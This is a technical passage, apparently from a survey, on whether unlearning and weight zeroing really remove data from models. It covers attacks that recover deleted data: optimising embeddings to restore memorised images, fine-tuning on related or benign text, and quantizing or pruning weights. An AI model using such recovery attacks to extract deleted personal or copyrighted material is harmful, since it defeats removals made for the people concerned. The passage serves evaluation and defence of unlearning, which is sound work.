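Real value vectors are often harder to read. Geva and colleagues did the same calculation for every neuron in their 16-layer model and picked out the 100 value vectors that most strongly favoured a single token. For 46 of them, that token was the next word in at least one of the 50 training texts that activated the neuron most. Nearly all of the 100 were in the top six layers. Value vectors in the lower layers rarely matched the next word, perhaps because later layers still have to transform what they add. But a value vector that makes no sense by itself may still be unsafe, since a downloader can write in a new key and see what the rest of the model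 does with the vector.

Hong and colleagues show that the effect of unlearning on a full-size model can depend largely on the activations. They made Llama 2 and OLMo, each with seven billion weights, unlearn ten well-known concepts. They then copied parts of the original models back in and measured how far the outputs returned to the original, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. Copying back the value vectors gave a score below 0.001, because unlearning had barely changed them. Copying back the activations in just the last two or three feed-forward layers gave a score of 0.8 or more. Someone with only the unlearned file could not carry out this attack, because it uses activations from the original model. But the result shows that the unlearned models still held most of what they needed to give the old answers.

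**Zeroing only the value** removes the answer from the neuron, but the key still fires on the old question. This makes the neuron easy to retrain. In each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, the two vectors change by

Δv = −η · a · g

Δk = −η · f′(k · x) · (v · g) · x

Here η is the step size, a is the activation and f′ is the slope of f. The vector g is the gradient, which points in the direction that would make the output worse. If someone fine-tunes the model to answer "florist", g is (−2/3, 0) at the start. With a step size of 0.5, the first step adds −0.5 · 3 · (−2/3, 0) = (1, 0) to the value vector and restores it exactly.

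But that person had to supply the word "florist", so they have learned nothing new. A surviving key matters more when the developer wants to remove a skill, because it can reduce the training needed to teach the skill again.

The key can also reveal something about the training data. According to the second formula, each step adds a multiple of the input x to the key, so the trained key is its starting value plus a weighted sum of inputs from the training text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this kind of decomposition for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The decomposition is only approximate for most language models, because their training procedures also rescale the steps. Still, a key that responds to an invented novelist's name suggests that the name was in the training data.

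A similar problem arises when a developer deletes only the last step of a computation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted their digit network's output for "3", all three of their measures of what someone could recover were the same as for the original network.

**Zeroing both** the key and the value leaves nothing of the old neuron to read. Ordinary fine-tuning can't revive it either, because the activation a and the product v · g are both zero, so neither the key nor the value changes. The same problem can arise in LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains two small matrices and adds their product to the model's weights. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) and *Stable-LoRA* (2026) both point out that training cannot start if both matrices are zero, so people usually set one to zero and fill the other with random numbers. *A Unified Study of LoRA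 Variants* (2026) adds that the random matrix then gets no gradient at first. This corresponds to zeroing only the value in the example, where the key stays the same in the first step and can change once the value is no longer zero.

A downloader can easily get around the missing gradients by putting small random numbers into the neuron. Researchers also restart inactive neurons so that they can go on learning. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), for example, does this by removing some of their negative weights. But a neuron that restarts from random numbers has no more information about the novelist than a newly added one. The lack of gradients therefore adds almost nothing to the protection that comes from erasing the old numbers.

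Gradients can also be missing when the old weights are still there. If the developer zeroes only the key of a ReLU neuron, fine-tuning normally leaves the key at zero, because software usually treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) describes the same difficulty for neurons that become inactive during training. With SiLU, a smoother function that Llama and NULLs use, the slope at zero is one half, so fine-tuning can move the key away from zero. However, each neuron in those models multiplies the results of two key vectors, and if both vectors are zero, neither gets a gradient. A developer who tested such a model by fine-tuning it might conclude that the neuron was empty, although anyone could still read its value vector.

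To clear a neuron in a NULLs model, the developer therefore has to overwrite both key vectors and the value vector. In models with bias terms, they also have to overwrite the neuron's own bias, which may come from the training data too.

### The cost to other articles

Masking one article leaves all the others intact. Zeroing its sinks damages them, because every sink belongs to about 75,000 articles. Each deletion in the Wikipedia model wipes 100 of the 8,000 sinks in every layer, so any particular sink has a 79 in 80 chance of surviving. The generator chooses the sinks for each article independently. After n deletions, the chance that a sink has survived is

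(1 − 100/8,000)^n = (79/80)^n

| Articles deleted | Sinks left per remaining article, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 88.2 |
| 55 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 28.4 |
| 183 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 0.2 |

These are averages for each layer. After 55 deletions, most of the remaining articles would have between 40 and 60 sinks left. Yet 55 articles are fewer than one in 100,000 of the articles in the model. After about 715 deletions, an average of one sink in the pool of 8,000 would still work.

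It is less clear how much knowledge the remaining articles would lose. Ghosal and colleagues trained several models on a quarter of Wikipedia with different numbers of sinks per article. The average truth ratio for facts found in only one article was about 5.8 with 250 sinks but about 1 with 50, which means that with 50 the correct answer was about as probable as the wrong ones. An article that starts with 100 sinks and loses half of them could do even worse, because the model was never trained to work with only those 50. But the 100 sinks might hold some facts more than once, so only a test of zeroing could show how much would be lost.

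Giving each article more sinks does not slow the damage if the pool grows in proportion, because each deletion still wipes one sink in 80. If each article uses a fraction r of the pool, about 0.69/r deletions destroy half of the sinks. Raising that number from 55 to 5,500 with 100 sinks per article would take a pool of about 800,000 sinks in each layer. Separate sinks for every article would avoid the problem, but six million articles would then need 600 million sinks per layer.

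Zeroing therefore works much better for a few large deletions than for many small ones. If a developer removes the *Harry Potter* books from a model with the same proportions, every other source loses about 1% of its sinks. If hundreds of people ask the developer to remove articles about them, the developer could zero the whole pool or retrain the damaged sinks on the remaining articles. But retraining takes time and requires the original data, and NULLs were meant to avoid the need for either.

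## Whether the data sit only in the weights that are zeroed

Setting weights to zero removes a fact only if nothing else in the model holds it. NULLs are designed to ensure this during training. Most models have nothing like a sink, so the developer has to search the finished model for the weights that hold the data. The search may miss some of them. It may also select weights that the model needs to retrieve the data but that do not contain them, like the key vector in the florist example. Either way, the model stops giving the answer once the weights are zero, and the developer may conclude that the data are gone.

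### Memorised pictures that came back

Image generators provide the clearest case. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into an embedding (a set of vectors), which guides every step. For some captions in the training data, the model produces a near-exact copy of the picture paired with that caption, whatever noise it starts from.

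Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, tried to stop this by zeroing a few weights in the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, the one that contains the value vectors. They scored the weights with Wanda, a formula from research on shrinking language models:

score(i, j) = |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight through which neuron j affects output i, and ‖h_j‖ is the overall size of the neuron's activations on a set of memorised prompts. The researchers zeroed a weight if its score was in the top 1% of its row and higher than its score for an empty prompt. Different sets of memorised prompts led them to select very similar weights, so they concluded that memorisation sits in a small part of the model that a developer can find and delete. Another method, NeMo, zeroes whole neurons in the cross-attention layers, through which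 the prompt influences the picture.

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026; first posted in July 2025) showed that the pictures survive both methods. (Hintersdorf had also worked on NeMo.) The study mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, because there is a public list of 500 prompts whose pictures that model has memorised. Newer models train on data with fewer duplicates and memorise less.

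Their technique, DoRI, leaves the pruned model as it is and changes the embedding. It adds noise to the memorised picture x, measures the pruned model's error L in predicting that noise, and adjusts the embedding y to reduce the error:

y ← y − η · ∇_y L(x, y)

Here η is the step size. The search started from the embedding of the original prompt and took 50 steps, each with fresh noise. The researchers then generated ten pictures from the resulting embedding. They counted the original picture as recovered if a copy-detection network gave at least one of the ten a similarity to it above 0.7.

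| Model and treatment | Recovered with the original prompt | Recovered with DoRI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unpruned | 98% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unpruned | 100% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Like the search for prompts in the *Harry Potter* experiment, DoRI only works for someone who already has the original. An embedding consists of tens of thousands of numbers, so the search could be writing the picture into them instead of drawing it from the weights. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same 50 steps on training pictures that the model had not memorised. The average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.48, but the search recovered almost none of them. Reproducing an arbitrary picture reliably took more than 500 steps,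 while a single step recovered 73% of the memorised pictures after NeMo, so most of the detail must have come from the weights. A model retrained without the memorised pictures would be a better control, but the difference is too large to leave much doubt.

Users of a hosted generator can only type text, but someone who has downloaded the model can skip the text encoder and supply any embedding they like.

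Zeroing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% removed the memorised pictures, but it also made the model much worse at generating other pictures. NeMo still failed after the researchers repeatedly reran it on the new embeddings and zeroed whatever it found.

### Does each picture have a location?

Kowalczuk and colleagues suspected that the pruning methods failed because there is no small set of weights to find. They took one memorised picture and ran DoRI from 100 random embeddings. All 100 runs reproduced the picture, and the final embeddings were further apart than the starting ones. Starting from the prompts of 100 unrelated pictures gave similar results. A developer therefore can't protect the picture by blocking its original prompt and similar ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the weights store the picture, because many different inputs could lead to the same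 stored copy.

The activations are more informative because both pruning methods use them to choose weights. In the layers that NeMo prunes, the activations from the 100 embeddings for one picture differed from one another about as much as those from 100 prompts for different memorised pictures. In the layers that Wanda prunes, they differed only slightly less.

As a result, the methods chose different weights depending on which embedding they started from. The researchers measured the overlap between two embeddings as the number of weights chosen for both, divided by the number chosen for either. For Wanda, this overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in six of seven layers, but in three of those NeMo had chosen no weights, which counted as perfect agreement. With both methods, the weights chosen for two embeddings for the same picture overlapped about as much as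 those chosen for prompts for different pictures.

Chavhan and colleagues may have kept finding the same weights because those weights respond to memorised prompts in general, without storing any particular picture.

The two methods also differ on which layers are involved, with NeMo attributing most of the memorisation to the first cross-attention layer it examined and Wanda finding it at every depth. But they search different kinds of layer, so they could not have chosen the same weights. The results show that two reasonable methods fail to locate a picture, but do not quite prove that it isn't stored in specific weights.

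Kowalczuk and colleagues then tried a removal method that does not depend on the data sitting in particular weights. They gave the memorised prompts to a pruned model, which produced substitute pictures that resembled the originals in content and style without copying them. They then repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce an original, and trained all the model's weights to produce a substitute from those embeddings instead. They mixed in ordinary training on other pictures to preserve the model's general ability.

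After five passes of this adversarial fine-tuning, DoRI recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single picture with many duplicates in the training data. A standard measure of image quality improved slightly. DoRI recovered 6% from Stable Diffusion 2.0. SISS, an existing method for unlearning individual pictures, left 39% recoverable in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adversarial fine-tuning did not work when the researchers limited the changes to a LoRA update, which supports their view that removal has to involve the whole model.

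This is far better than pruning, but the researchers tested the model with the same kind of search they had trained it to resist. A developer can't tell from the result what someone could recover by fine-tuning the model or reading its activations.

### Finding memorised text in language models

Methods for finding memorised text work better than chance, but not well enough for a clean deletion. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) first tested five methods on sentences whose location in the model they already knew. They used sentences about things that became known only in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant, and taught each to a separate copy of an older model. For each sentence, they let training change only a small random selection of value vectors, then checked whether the methods could find the corresponding neurons.

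All five methods did much better than random guessing. The best, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons to switch off together. When the researchers stored the sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and used Hard Concrete to select 0.5%, the selection included more than 80% of the neurons that stored it in three of four models.

They also applied the methods to passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. In Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected with Hard Concrete reduced accuracy (the share of tokens the model predicted correctly) by 58 percentage points on the target passage and 15 points on other memorised passages. With integrated gradients, accuracy fell by only 32 points on the target and 5 points on the others.

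Switching off the neurons for one passage affected related passages more than unrelated ones. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and similar confusion occurred between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If it does, no search method can separate them.

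The passages also seem to be spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, switching off about 300 neurons, a few in each of 47 layers, erased more of a passage than switching off the same number in one layer. The only exception was the lowest layer tested, where switching off neurons also damaged the other passages. The experiments covered only feed-forward neurons, so they would have missed anything stored in the attention layers.

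In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) got better results by searching for individual weights instead of whole neurons. Their method, Balanced Subnet, looks for weights that the model needs to reproduce the memorised passages and penalises choosing weights that matter for other text. Zeroing the chosen weights in Pythia 6.9B reduced the share of test passages the model could reproduce from 89.3% to 6.5%, in about four minutes. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 19.5 to 22.7. In the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the share fell from 53.5% to 9.1% and perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0.

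These are among the best results for zeroing in an ordinary language model. However, the researchers count a passage as memorised only if the model completes it exactly when given the opening and always picking the most probable token. Near-verbatim copies and passages that appear only under random sampling don't count. NeMo and Wanda also looked successful when the test used only the original prompt, so the 6.5% figure is best read as the share of passages that the model still reproduced in this test after Balanced Subnet was applied. Other passages may remain in the weights.

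Results from such methods can also vary a lot between experiments. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* includes tests on small models that had learned number sequences with deliberate errors. Hard Concrete left 9% of the faulty sequences in place and kept accuracy on correct ones at 95%. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), Hard Concrete removed all the faulty sequences, but accuracy fell to 75%. The models in the two papers were almost equally accurate before the edit, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the method.

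### Traces in the attention and gate weights

The research on language models so far in this section mostly assumes that facts and passages sit in feed-forward layers. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, looked at all the large matrices in Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning it on TOFU, the set of questions about fictional authors. They tried to remove 20 of the 200 authors. For each weight matrix W, they estimated the part that deals with the forget set:

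W⁺ = W · Σ_F · (Σ_F + Σ_R)†

Σ_F shows which directions are common in the matrix's inputs when the model reads the forget set, and Σ_R shows the same for the retain set. The dagger marks a generalised inverse. W⁺ contains the matrix's whole response to a direction that occurs only with the forget set, and half its response to a direction that is equally strong in both sets. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of W⁺ from W, which needs no further training.

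W⁺ was largest, relative to the size of the original matrix, in the query and key matrices of the attention layers and the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers. Query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point in the text. Feed-forward neurons have separate key vectors, and in Llama the gate matrix is one of two matrices that together act as those keys.

| Matrices edited | Overall score | Exact memorisation left |
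|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.028 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.076 |
| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.554 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.505 |

The overall score combines forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to attacks that detect whether a text was in the training data. Exact memorisation is 0 for a model that matches the retrained reference and 1 for the model before unlearning. The last row includes the value vectors. If the table reflects where the data are stored, a developer who zeroed only feed-forward value vectors would miss most of the data.

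There are two reasons for caution. First, the strength of the edit seems to have varied between matrices. The scores in the top row match those of a version in which the researchers edited each matrix in proportion to the relative size of W⁺. That rule would give the matrices in the last row weaker edits, which may partly explain their poor score. Second, the query, key and gate matrices control retrieval, so an edit to them could score well on outputs but leave the facts in the value vectors, as zeroing the key does in the florist example. Chang and colleagues mention earlier research by Hase and others, which found that success in editing a fact at some location does not indicate whether the model stores it there.

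The table doesn't establish where the facts are stored, so a developer who plans to zero weights has to check both the attention and feed-forward layers.

### Spare copies and counterweights

A search can also fail because the model stores the same thing more than once. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score of "florist", while the scores of "architect" and "teacher" stay at zero. Together they give "florist" a probability of 99.5%. With either neuron switched off, the probability is still 91%, so someone who tests the neurons one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Switching off both reduces it to 33%. Chang and colleagues saw something similar in real models. One of their methods, which measured the effect of removing each neuron by itself, did not give the best results when they removed many neurons together.

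Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four larger models, with seven to nine billion weights, whether statements were true or false, and found the one or two neurons in each that contributed most to the verdict. They then set those neurons to the activations they would have had for the opposite verdict. The models kept 43–47% of their original margin in favour of the right answer, so other parts of the network must have been supplying that share.

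Removing part of a model can also change what the remaining parts do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled single attention layers and found that another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to reduce the probability of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy. The paper traced part of the effect to a few neurons that erase what earlier parts of the model contributed.

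Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair happens without any backup switching on. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "florist" and a later neuron, which responds to the first, subtracts 1, so together they add 2. If a researcher removes the first neuron, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The score therefore falls by only 2, although the first neuron was contributing 3.

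They call the later neuron a counterweight. To test the idea, they varied the signal from the main neurons gradually and measured the contribution E of each later component:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative γ. A backup that switched on would produce a bend or a jump in the graph, but the contributions mostly followed straight lines. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The experiment covers only one-word verdicts, so it may not describe how models recall a biography or a passage from a novel.

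If this account is right, self-repair alone does not show that a second copy exists. Self-repair would still cause researchers who rank neurons by the effect of removing them to rank some too low, and a developer might then leave those neurons in the file.

The same study shows that setting a neuron to zero does not always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. A neutral value would be 4. Zero is far below even 3, so it affects the later layers like an extreme version of "false". In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, zeroing this neuron when the statement is true gives λ = −4. A model may therefore fail a test after zeroing because its later layers receive unusual inputs, even though the information is still available elsewhere.

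### Relearning after half the neurons are zero

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) zeroed a much larger part of three small language models trained to label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and zeroed the top half. In DistilBERT, the F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. They then retrained the model, and after two passes through the data its score was back at 0.915.

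Before the pruning, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. When the concept came back after retraining, they were most common two layers earlier. Neurons that newly responded to place names had often responded to something related before. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" as well.

Lo and colleagues retrained the models on data full of labelled place names, so the models could have learned the concept again. The results therefore do not show that pruned knowledge survives, although people sometimes cite such results as evidence that it does. Showing this would have required comparing the pruned model with one that had never learned about places. The study does show that a model can acquire the same knowledge again after its neurons are zeroed. Relearning attacks test for surviving knowledge more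 directly, because the training data leave out the facts that the tester hopes to recover.

A control experiment also casts doubt on the choice of neurons. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the half of the neurons that responded most to place names reduced the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385. Zeroing a random half reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the chosen neurons had been the main store of what the model needed for the task, zeroing them should have lowered the score more than zeroing a random half.

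### What a zeroing test has to show

Most of these experiments measure how much the chosen weights matter. The argument for zeroing depends on what the other weights contain. A neuron can be essential for producing a passage while enough of the passage remains elsewhere to recover it. A developer who wants to rely on zeroing should therefore test the model that is left, and the test should establish the following:

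- **The removed data are no easier to recover than from a retrained reference.** Both models should face the same attack with the same amount of effort. DoRI is informative because 50 steps recovered most memorised pictures and almost none of the others. With 1,000 steps, it might have recovered everything and shown nothing.
- **Recovery fails from many starting points.** The original prompt is the easiest route to block. The test should include inputs that an optimiser has found, starting both near the original prompt and far from it.
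- **The rest of the network holds no usable traces.** This means reading activations in attention and feed-forward layers at every depth, including layers in which the developer zeroed nothing.
- **The model does not relearn unusually fast.** The developer can put random numbers into the zeroed neurons, fine-tune on half of the forget set and test on the other half. The reference should have the same neurons reset, since damage alone can change how fast a model learns.
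- **The result holds for the worst items as well as on average.** Heavily repeated items deserve separate results, because the one picture that survived adversarial fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was of this kind.

Instead of training a second large model for comparison, a developer can invent some documents before training, add half of them to the training data and hold out the rest. After zeroing the weights that seem to hold the added documents, the developer can check whether those documents are any easier to recover than the held-out ones. This would test the method on text that exists in only one place, so it would be weaker evidence about a famous novel that is widely quoted.

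## Recovery by fine-tuning, compressing or perturbing the weights

Zeroing destroys the old values of the chosen weights. Most unlearning methods are gentler. They train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, which changes its weights by a small amount Δ:

W_unlearned = W_original + Δ

Developers keep Δ small because larger changes damage other things the model has learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compared learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Three popular unlearning benchmarks use rates of at most 0.00001, whereas Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model with a rate of up to 0.0003.

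The unlearned model therefore stays close to the original, and a second small change may be enough to undo the first. The person making that change doesn't need to know the original weights. Researchers have recovered deleted data by fine-tuning on other text, rounding the weights to save memory, and even setting the smallest weights to zero.

A model may answer correctly after such an attack even if it no longer held the data, because the attack may have taught it the answer or made the answer easier to guess. The same attack therefore has to be run on the retrained reference, which was trained without the data. Only the difference between the two models' results is evidence of recovery.

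### Recovery without any of the deleted data

The clearest comparison comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They used a range of methods to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, then fine-tuned it on the other 49,500.

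The 500 deleted aeroplane pictures were untypical. A network classifies a typical aeroplane correctly whether or not it was trained on that picture, so typical pictures can't show whether the network still holds information about them. The retrained reference network classified slightly under half of the untypical aeroplanes correctly. With several methods, the unlearned networks also got about half right, so by this measure the unlearning had worked. But after fine-tuning on the retained pictures, those networks got nearly all the deleted ones right, while the reference stayed below 50% after the same fine-tuning.

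The fine-tuning data could not have taught the unlearned networks those 500 pictures, so what they regained must have come from their weights. But the attack requires the retain set, which someone who downloads a language model rarely has. The effect was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced that set with new pictures of the same kind.

They also measured how far each method had moved the weights from their original values. In general, the further a method had moved them, the better the network resisted the attack. A second measurement pointed the same way. They mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions:

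W(t) = (1 − t) · W_original + t · W_unlearned

With SCRUB, one of the most vulnerable methods, mixtures of the original network and the unlearned one worked about as well as either network alone. Accuracy collapsed in mixtures of the original and the retrained reference, because retraining had led to a different solution rather than staying near the old one as SCRUB had.

### A test that does not teach the answers

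Language models are harder to test this way. Many researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and measure how quickly the answers return. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, reports that this attack weakens both its method and a rival one. But a model that had never seen the forget set would also learn from it, so the result is hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with a model retrained without that data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes that comparison, and its method resisted relearning better than several older methods but not as well as the retrained model.

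In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had found a way to avoid teaching the answers. The test in Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, works as follows:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, such as the randomly chosen birth years of invented people. Knowing some of them must not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
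3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model answers the last group correctly, it cannot have learned those answers in step 3. Fine-tuning has undone a general suppression of this kind of fact. The attacker needs a good part of the forget set, but not the part they hope to recover.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts, including the years of historical events. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forget set less probable while continuing to train on the retain set. Each time, they fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157 others with multiple-choice questions. They summarised the results as a ratio:

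recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The rate was above 88% in every case where unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

A recovery rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the facts were still there, because a model that knew nothing would get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% after fine-tuning and the unlearned model scores 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or about 89%, but a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 25/70, or 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the unlearned model's rate to 37/45, or 82%. The correction is modest here, but it would be much larger for a method that had removed most of the facts.

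The invented birth years allow the missing comparison with a model that was never taught them. That model scored at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself revealed little about the birth years.

The researchers also checked that the test could find facts they knew were in the weights. They taught a model a set of birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the years while still giving the others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 32%, but fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 92%.

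The test can miss facts that are still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different way, for example in different layers, undoing this for some facts might not help with the others. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the facts are gone, although a high score is strong evidence that they survived. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

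### Harmless text as a reminder

An attacker may not need any of the forget set to recover deleted text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 wrote without using any of the excerpt's text. Then they gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages from the excerpt and compared its continuations with the book using ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical texts.

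| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on general facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Recovering deleted data by fine-tuning a model on related text is known as benign relearning, because that text is harmless and easy to find. The score before unlearning was 0.84. Learning afresh cannot explain these results, because nobody could work out dozens of words of a novel from a description of its characters.

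A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this recovery works. They trained a model on long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept appearing, then made it unlearn lists containing that pair. They fine-tuned it again on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so this second round never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced it in every test. The rate was 97% with five appearances, 23% with three and zero with one. Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not broken the link between them, so once the model produced "Anthony" again, it went on to produce "Mark".

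It is less clear what kind of text works best. In the experiment with names, gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of tests, which suggests the text has to be related to the deleted data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. They point out that an earlier benchmark used larger sets of related text than of unrelated text, so the related text also gave the model more training. When they allowed every set the same number of steps and took the best result for each, most of the related text's advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. But in that test they measured overlap with the original model's answers, and some of that overlap could come from restored fluency.

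Their experiment on TOFU is more convincing because it counts only exact names. They made Llama 2 unlearn ten invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning. Training on questions that asked for different authors' full names worked consistently better than training on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. In one case, the first method restored names within a few steps, while the second restored none.

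This seems to happen because unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had less effect on the names that followed. Any training that restores the phrase also restores the names. A company could do this by accident if its training documents use the same format as the forget set.

This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning so that the model can't meet the training objective by suppressing one phrase. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues did this, the names did not return under the same attack after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also retained more knowledge about the remaining authors. Someone with the weights can still try other kinds of text.

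### Rounding the weights

Quantizing an unlearned model, usually to 4 bits per weight, can bring the deleted data back without any training data at all. In its simplest form, quantization divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one:

step = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.231 to 0.219. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so both values become 0.2 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the rounding is to the nearest multiple of 0.00625, so they become 0.23125 and 0.21875, which preserves the change.

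Zhang and colleagues tested this on the *Harry Potter* books and on news articles, using six unlearning methods. Four of them protect the model's other knowledge, either by training on the retain set or by keeping the model's outputs on it close to the original ones. With those four, the model retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the actual text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

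| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs kept close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, outputs kept close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The reference row shows that rounding alone does not make models better at continuing these books. It also shows that two of the four methods did not match the reference even at full precision. A score near zero means the developer removed more than retraining would have.

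Rounding does not fully explain the recovery. In the example, the change of 0.012 was lost because neither value was near a boundary between two steps. Other weights lie near a boundary, and the same change would move them by a whole step of 0.1. If weights are spread evenly, about 12% of them move by a step, so the average change is still 0.012. Since a model adds up the effects of very many weights, small changes in all of them should mostly survive rounding.

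Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, found that unlearning changed only some of the weights. Much unlearning code stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that distance, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value after every such step. Near 0.001, the gaps are small enough for the weight to change.

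As a result, unlearning left between 83% and 95% of the weights unchanged in two widely used codebases. One was Zhang and colleagues' own, and the other had the problem only on a single graphics processor. Nearly all the changes were to weights close to zero, and some 4-bit formats erase these changes because they round such weights to zero or close to it.

To test the explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding during unlearning. They rounded each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small steps on average. After ten passes through the news articles, the 4-bit model's score for reproducing them fell from 30.2 to 0.09. The unlearning had removed too much from those models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with models whose unlearning they had stopped earlier. Quantization then raised the score by about 25 points with ordinary rounding and about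 2 points with random rounding.

Much of the published 4-bit recovery therefore comes from a software fault rather than a limit on unlearning. Even with the fix, the coarsest kinds of rounding still brought back part of the text. The fix also changes how far a given learning rate moves the model, so developers have to choose the rate again. For models already released, the cause of the recovery makes no difference to a downloader.

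### When setting weights to zero restores the data

Pruning the smallest weights can have the same effect. In an informal replication from 2026, someone made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn some of TOFU's invented authors and then compressed it in several ways. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 for the retrained reference.

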